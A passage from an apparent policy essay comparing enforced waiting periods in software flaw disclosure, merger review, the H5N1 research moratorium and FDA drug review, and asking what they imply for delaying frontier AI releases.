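Before adopting a deadline, Google's researchers had let vendors decide for over a decade when the details of a flaw came out. Many fixes took more than six months, according to Google Project Zero (2019), and vendors never fixed some of the flaws. The team can enforce the deadline without a court or contract, because it already has the information and only has to publish it. But publishing may also harm the vendor's customers, who are left with a public flaw and no patch.

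The first row below gives Google Project Zero's own count of reports since it introduced the grace period. The second adds up the entries in its public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, for flaws reported in 2026 whose 90 days had run out by 3 November.

| Reports | Closed by day 90 | Closed in the grace period | No fix in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,927, February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,629 (85%) | 238 (12%) | 60 (3%) |
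| 46, reported in 2026 | 37 (80%) | 3 (7%) | 6 (13%) |

The team's headline figure of 96.9% fixed "under deadline" includes fixes made during the grace period. Vendors met the original deadline about 85% of the time. Google is the source for both rows, but it eventually makes its reports public and vendors announce their patches, so outsiders can check many of the dates.

Five of the six overdue flaws in 2026 were in Google's Android software or Pixel phones, and two of those dated from 17 March. The team is evidently willing to list its employer's failures in public. But the threat of publication has not made Google fix these flaws. The 46 reports are too few to show whether compliance has worsened overall.

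The effect of the deadline itself on repair times is harder to measure. Schoen (2022) found that the average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days for 2019 reports to 52 days for 2021 reports. But Project Zero's researchers had also changed which products they examined, and no comparable group of vendors worked without a deadline. Schoen adds that vendors may handle Project Zero's reports faster because they know publication will follow. If they neglect other people's reports as a result, the figures overstate the benefit to security.

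### The quarrel with Microsoft, and the rule since then

In January 2015 Microsoft asked Google not to publish details of a Windows flaw until Tuesday the 13th, when it planned to release a fix on its regular monthly patch day. Google published the details and sample code on the 11th (Naked Security, 2015). In Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), Chris Betz of the company's security centre conceded that Google had kept to its announced timetable, but said the decision felt less like principle than like a "gotcha". He argued that criminals attack flaws more often when the details come out before a fix, and thought it would be wrong for Microsoft's researchers to put competitors under this kind of pressure.

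Google replied that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because anyone with the skills to turn a report into a working attack could find other flaws anyway. The two companies were partly addressing different questions, since Betz compared flaws published with and without a fix, while Google defended the effect of a deadline on all vendors over many years.

A month after the quarrel, Google (2015) added the 14-day grace period and stopped deadlines from expiring on weekends or US public holidays. The grace period would have covered Microsoft's patch. The change counts as rewriting a limit under pressure from a competitor, but it applied to every vendor, and Google still published when a vendor missed the longer deadline.

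Exceptions for individual vendors have been rare. By July 2025 Google had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest wait was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that many companies had to address together. Four others involved flaws that attackers were already exploiting, for which the normal limit was seven days. Willis (2020), writing for the team, explains that it wants to apply deadlines "without fear or favour" so that vendors believe it will enforce them. A vendor that knows about the ten exceptions can still expect to be treated like everyone else.

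Google once intended to shorten both periods, and Willis (2021) thought the team could probably move to 84 days plus 28 in 2022 and go lower later, but the rule is still 90 plus 30. Since July 2025, the team has publicly announced each report of a flaw within about a week of making it, naming the vendor, the product and the day the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). Outsiders can therefore track the deadline before it expires, which they could not do for most of the holds on AI models in 2026.

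AI may now be making this arrangement less useful. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who agreed with the makers of Linux distributions to a five-day embargo on a flaw called Dirty Frag. Other people had independently found the same class of flaw and published it within hours, before any distribution had a patch ready. A head start for defenders, like the one Landolt and colleagues model, lasts only until somebody else finds the flaw. If attackers can work out a flaw from its patch in half an hour, withholding the details for another 30 days protects users who are slow to install the patch much less than it used to.

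### Thirty days before a merger

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, typically for 30 days, before completing it. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information in a "Second Request", PYMNTS explains. If they conclude that a deal may substantially lessen competition, they can ask a court to stop it, as Business Law Today's *A Cautionary Tale* notes. The 30-day window in President Trump's order on AI models is voluntary and gives reviewers no comparable way to stop a release.

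During the wait, the two companies must remain separate businesses. They can plan how to combine, but neither may take control of the other, and they may not exchange competitively sensitive information such as customers' prices. Lawyers call a breach "gun jumping". The maximum penalty is now $53,088 a day for each violation, according to Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026).

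The largest penalty for gun jumping came in January 2025. Verdun, an oil producer, had agreed in July 2021 to buy a rival, EP Energy, for $1.4 billion. According to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Secures Record Gun Jumping Penalty* (2025), the FTC alleged that the purchase agreement immediately stopped EP from developing certain wells and required it to get approval for spending above $250,000. It also alleged that staff at XCL, Verdun's sister company, supervised EP's well designs and dealt with its customers, and that Verdun and EP coordinated some prices. The Justice Department's *Oil Companies to Pay Record Civil Penalty for Violating Antitrust Pre-Transaction Notification* adds that this happened when the US oil market was short of supply.

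According to Demetriou's *FTC secures record USD5.68 million gun-jumping penalty*, the breach allegedly lasted 94 days. The companies settled for about $5.7 million, or about 0.4% of the deal's price, and the buyers and EP each paid half. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the penalty exceeded what they gained by acting early, but a buyer who badly wanted control could afford it.

The fine is probably not the main reason companies wait. The agencies can oppose the merger itself, which matters far more to them than a few million dollars, and a large merger would be very hard to complete in secret. Waiting also does the companies fairly little harm, because both keep their customers and income in the meantime.

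Enforcement against less visible breaches is rare. Mondaq's *Rare FTC-DOJ Joint Gun-Jumping Action Results in Record Penalty* reports that the FTC had not taken part in a gun-jumping case since 1999, although the Justice Department had brought one in August 2024. Few cases could mean that few companies take control early, or that few are caught. Gibson Dunn says many of the terms the FTC objected to are typical of oil and gas deals, which suggests that other companies had used them without being fined.

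In 2026 the medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech paid $12 million for failing to notify the agencies of a sale, more than the oil companies paid for acting during the waiting period. According to Weil's *Mind the Threshold*, the FTC alleged that they had structured the deal so that Edwards could buy two competing companies without waiting for clearance each time. A&O Shearman's *DOJ and FTC Extract Record $12 Million in Civil Penalties* calculates that the agencies could have sought about $77 million.

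The private equity firm KKR agreed in August 2026 to pay $250 million, the largest penalty under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act. The Justice Department had accused it of altering documents, leaving them out or failing to file across at least 16 transactions. Medina, Whittaker and Lang (2026), in *Private equity firm KKR to pay $250M for alleged HSR Act violations*, report that a court approved the settlement two days after the department announced it. KKR disputes the department's position and says that outside law firms will reimburse the whole penalty. If they do, the penalty will cost KKR nothing directly.

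### The moratorium on bird flu experiments

By late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US advisory board asked Nature and Science to publish the work without details that might help someone repeat it. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced in both journals that they would stop such experiments for 60 days, with no agency or daily fine to enforce the pause.

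The moratorium covered any research likely to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, as well as experiments with the altered viruses that already existed. Researchers could still study how easily natural strains spread. The signatories wanted to give governments and scientists time to discuss the risks.

The 60-day moratorium would have ended on 20 March. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, experts recommended extending it, and the researchers did so without setting a new end date. Its length then depended mostly on how quickly governments decided what safety conditions to set. That summer, Anthony Fauci, whose institute paid for much American flu research, urged the researchers to keep waiting.

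On 23 January 2013, 40 researchers announced the end of the moratorium, 369 days after it began. They wrote that laboratories should resume the work only in countries that had settled the conditions for it. Scientists in the United States, or with American funding, were to wait for new federal rules, which followed the next month. The group that had declared the moratorium therefore decided when its purpose had been met, but left governments part of the decision about when work could resume.

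Researchers extended this limit to about six times its announced length. No signatory is publicly known to have broken it, though nobody inspected the laboratories to confirm that the experiments had stopped. Several things made waiting easier than it would be in a commercial race. The two leading teams had already done their main experiments, and both published their papers by June 2012, so neither risked losing credit for the discovery. Few laboratories could do the work safely, their leaders knew one another, and many depended on the same funders.

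A later American pause relied more openly on the government's power as a funder. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for certain experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the restriction in December 2017. A government can stop research it funds without having to detect a violation, but it can't use this power to stop research it doesn't fund.

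### A due date for drug reviewers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the reviews, and the agency accepts target dates for completing them. The target for a standard review was first 12 months and later 10, and the target for priority drugs is six. If the agency misses the date, the drug is not automatically approved, and the agency can meet the target by refusing approval or asking for more evidence. But Congress has to renew the fee system every five years, so the agency has a strong reason to finish on time.

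*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined whether this pressure affected the quality of decisions. It found that after the law took effect, approvals bunched up in the weeks just before the deadlines. It then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

| What happened to the drug later | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
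|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| Given a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| At least one dosage form discontinued by the manufacturer | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

For example, if 1% of other drugs were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 5% of drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The intervals are very wide because serious problems are rare, so the true effect could be small or very large.

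Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and are also more likely to cause trouble, which would make approvals near the deadline look bad even if nobody had rushed. This doesn't fit the results perfectly, because the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, many of which were presumably difficult too. But that group also included drugs the agency had approved quickly because the evidence was clear.

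Three FDA employees, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, replied in the same journal. They disputed the study's data and said the agency's own figures showed no significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Carpenter and colleagues corrected some of their data but stood by their main conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and a different group of co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. This strengthens the case somewhat, although the lead author was the same and the study was also observational.

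If Carpenter is right, an agency can have an excellent record of meeting its deadlines because it sometimes ends reviews too soon. The same concern applies to the testers who reportedly had less than a week with OpenAI's o3. A minimum testing period avoids the incentive to stop early, since testers gain nothing by finishing before it ends.

### What the four cases have in common, and where AI differs

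Four features might make a fixed waiting period hold: a public date, an outside enforcer, a penalty larger than the gain from moving early, and few competitors.

| | Public date | Outside enforcer | Penalty larger than the gain | Few competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Yes, early in the 90 days since 2025 | Google, for other companies' software | Often, though it is publicity and not a fine | No, but only the vendor can issue the official fix |
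| Mergers | Set by law, though filings are confidential | Two agencies and the courts | Unclear for fines, probably yes if the deal is at risk | Usually two companies per deal |
| H5N1 research | For the first 60 days only | None, apart from funders' influence | No formal penalty | Yes |
| Drug review | Companies know it and often announce it | Congress, indirectly | No fine for a late review | One agency reviews each drug |

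No case clearly has all four features, but people mostly kept to the waiting periods. The H5N1 moratorium lasted without an enforcer, and Project Zero's rule works without fines. Four well-known cases cannot show which feature matters most, especially because failed arrangements are less likely to become well known.

In all these cases, breaking the limit would have gained people little against their rivals. A merging company doesn't usually win a market by taking control a few weeks early. The virologists had already secured the main discovery. A software vendor that finishes a patch late only leaves its own customers exposed, so the deadline pushes it to do something they already want. A frontier AI developer that waits, by contrast, may lose customers and part of a lead of only a few months. Project Zero's 96.9% is therefore evidence that companies can finish safety work on time, but it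 is little evidence of whether they would postpone a valuable product.

AI development also lacks an obvious start date for a waiting period. Flaw reports, merger filings and drug applications all leave a dated record with someone other than the party bound by the deadline, but the developer alone decides when a training run has ended. A law on waiting periods could fix this by requiring developers to notify an agency when they finish training, as merging companies notify the FTC, and by penalizing late or false notices.

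Using a new model internally is more like taking control of a company before a merger closes than like completing the merger. In the oil case, the agencies could find evidence of early control in the purchase agreement, but they brought the case more than three years after the deal was signed. A developer that broke a 90-day research wait could train several more models in that time.

The merger fines would also be far too small to deter AI developers. At $53,088 a day, a developer that ignored an entire 90-day wait would owe about $4.8 million, a trivial sum compared with what Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. A fine based on worldwide turnover, like those in the EU's AI Act, could be large enough to deter them. An order that kept the resulting model off the market could also work, because it would remove much of the reason for starting early.

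Frontier AI resembles the H5N1 case mainly in having few competitors. Only a handful of companies can train the strongest models, so few would have to agree to a joint wait. But those companies answer to investors instead of a shared research funder, and some are in China, where an American agency could not enforce the wait. The virologists also agreed to stop after the main result had been achieved, whereas AI developers would have to agree while they still expect to be first to achieve theirs.
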